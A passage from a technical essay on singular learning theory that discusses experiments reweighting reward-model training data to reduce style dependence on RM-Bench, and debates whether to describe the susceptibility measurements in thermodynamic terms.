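| Target with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

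The simpler target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Easy accuracy fell by almost as much, so the intervention made the model less dependent on style without making it more accurate overall. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat, 14 for mathematics and almost nothing for code.

SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained model, improved Hard accuracy by up to 10.3 points in its main tests. The largest gain was 13.2 points when it used examples from RM-Bench to find those features. This second figure is the fairer comparison with patterning, which also used RM-Bench to set its target, but the comparison is only approximate because SteerRM was tested on other reward models. Better data can achieve far more, as a reward model trained on a curated set of 40 million pairs scores 93.5 on Hard.

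A simpler baseline weighted the pairs by length alone. It overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, much more than the susceptibility-based method did. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond length. But RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent test, because the researchers consulted it when they chose the intervention's target and strength.

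As a side effect, the reweighting lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer had beaten a much shorter refusal, and whose weights patterning had reduced. Restoring those weights to 1 cut the drop to 13.3 points and left the gain on Hard intact. This is useful for alignment work because developers can inspect and correct weights on individual examples.

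The weights from Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy in other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points in the 2B model and 13.6 in the 27B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, so reusing the weights saves substantial compute.

### What the successes support

The reward-model experiment does not test the asymptotic theory. Its observables are benchmark losses rather than LLC estimates, and the calculation does not use λ. The sampler ran at nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, and the calculation did not require a plateau. The covariance formula would still hold even if the volume law failed completely at that temperature.

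The experiment also made much larger changes than the small ones the formula describes. The intended first-order shifts were as large as the losses. About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights under the simpler target and 18% under the finer one. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, which only roughly follows the theory. Wang, Donoway and Murfet conclude that linear response gives a direction for the intervention, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

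It is unclear how much the sampling itself contributes. At these settings, the soft-rank threshold is a curvature of about 167. If most curvatures are below that and the losses are nearly linear over the sampled region, each covariance is close to the product of the benchmark loss's gradient and the gradient of the training pair's loss relative to the average, divided by γ. A method that compared those gradients directly would then give similar weights without a sampler. Running both methods with the same target would show whether the sampled distribution adds anything.

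The bracket experiment comes closer to testing the theory because it targets λ̂. A stronger version would estimate the free energy of each solution over a range of temperatures, predict what share of retrained models would adopt each rule, and compare the prediction with the result. An accurate prediction would support a Bayesian account of training at finite data. Evidence for λ in particular would also require a plateau.

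### What to call the measurements

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob proposes using terms from statistical physics, which would reflect this distinction. Researchers would describe the field as a thermodynamic interpretation of machine learning. Vaintrob praises the work of Baker and colleagues on susceptibilities and the studies of attention heads, but argues that these results rely on more general links between thermodynamics, information theory and Bayesian learning, and that none of them assumes a singularity controls the network's behaviour.

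Papers by Timaeus researchers already use much of this vocabulary. Baker and colleagues treat a neural network as a "Bayesian statistical mechanical system." *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) presents the subject as linear response in Bayesian learning and derives susceptibilities from the fluctuation–dissipation theorem of statistical physics. Wang and Murfet still give two reasons for keeping singular learning theory. It supplies λ as a measure of complexity, and it supplies the mathematical framework in which they define susceptibilities. The first reason applies to the bracket experiment. The second is weaker, because the definition works equally well for regular models.

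*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) takes a position between the two. It describes response functions as finite-sample counterparts to the asymptotic quantities of singular learning theory, and reports that they behave in qualitatively consistent ways across mixture models, reduced-rank regression and neural networks. Under this description, researchers can use the measurements without assuming that they have reached the asymptotic limit, and can still check whether the measurements agree with the asymptotic quantities.

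Physical terms need as much care as mathematical ones, since λ̂ is a heat capacity only on a plateau. Calling λ̂ "complexity" is a bigger problem for alignment, because it suggests that learning will lead to the network with the lower value. A single estimate at one temperature does not justify that prediction, even if it is an excellent guide to which parts of a network respond to which data.
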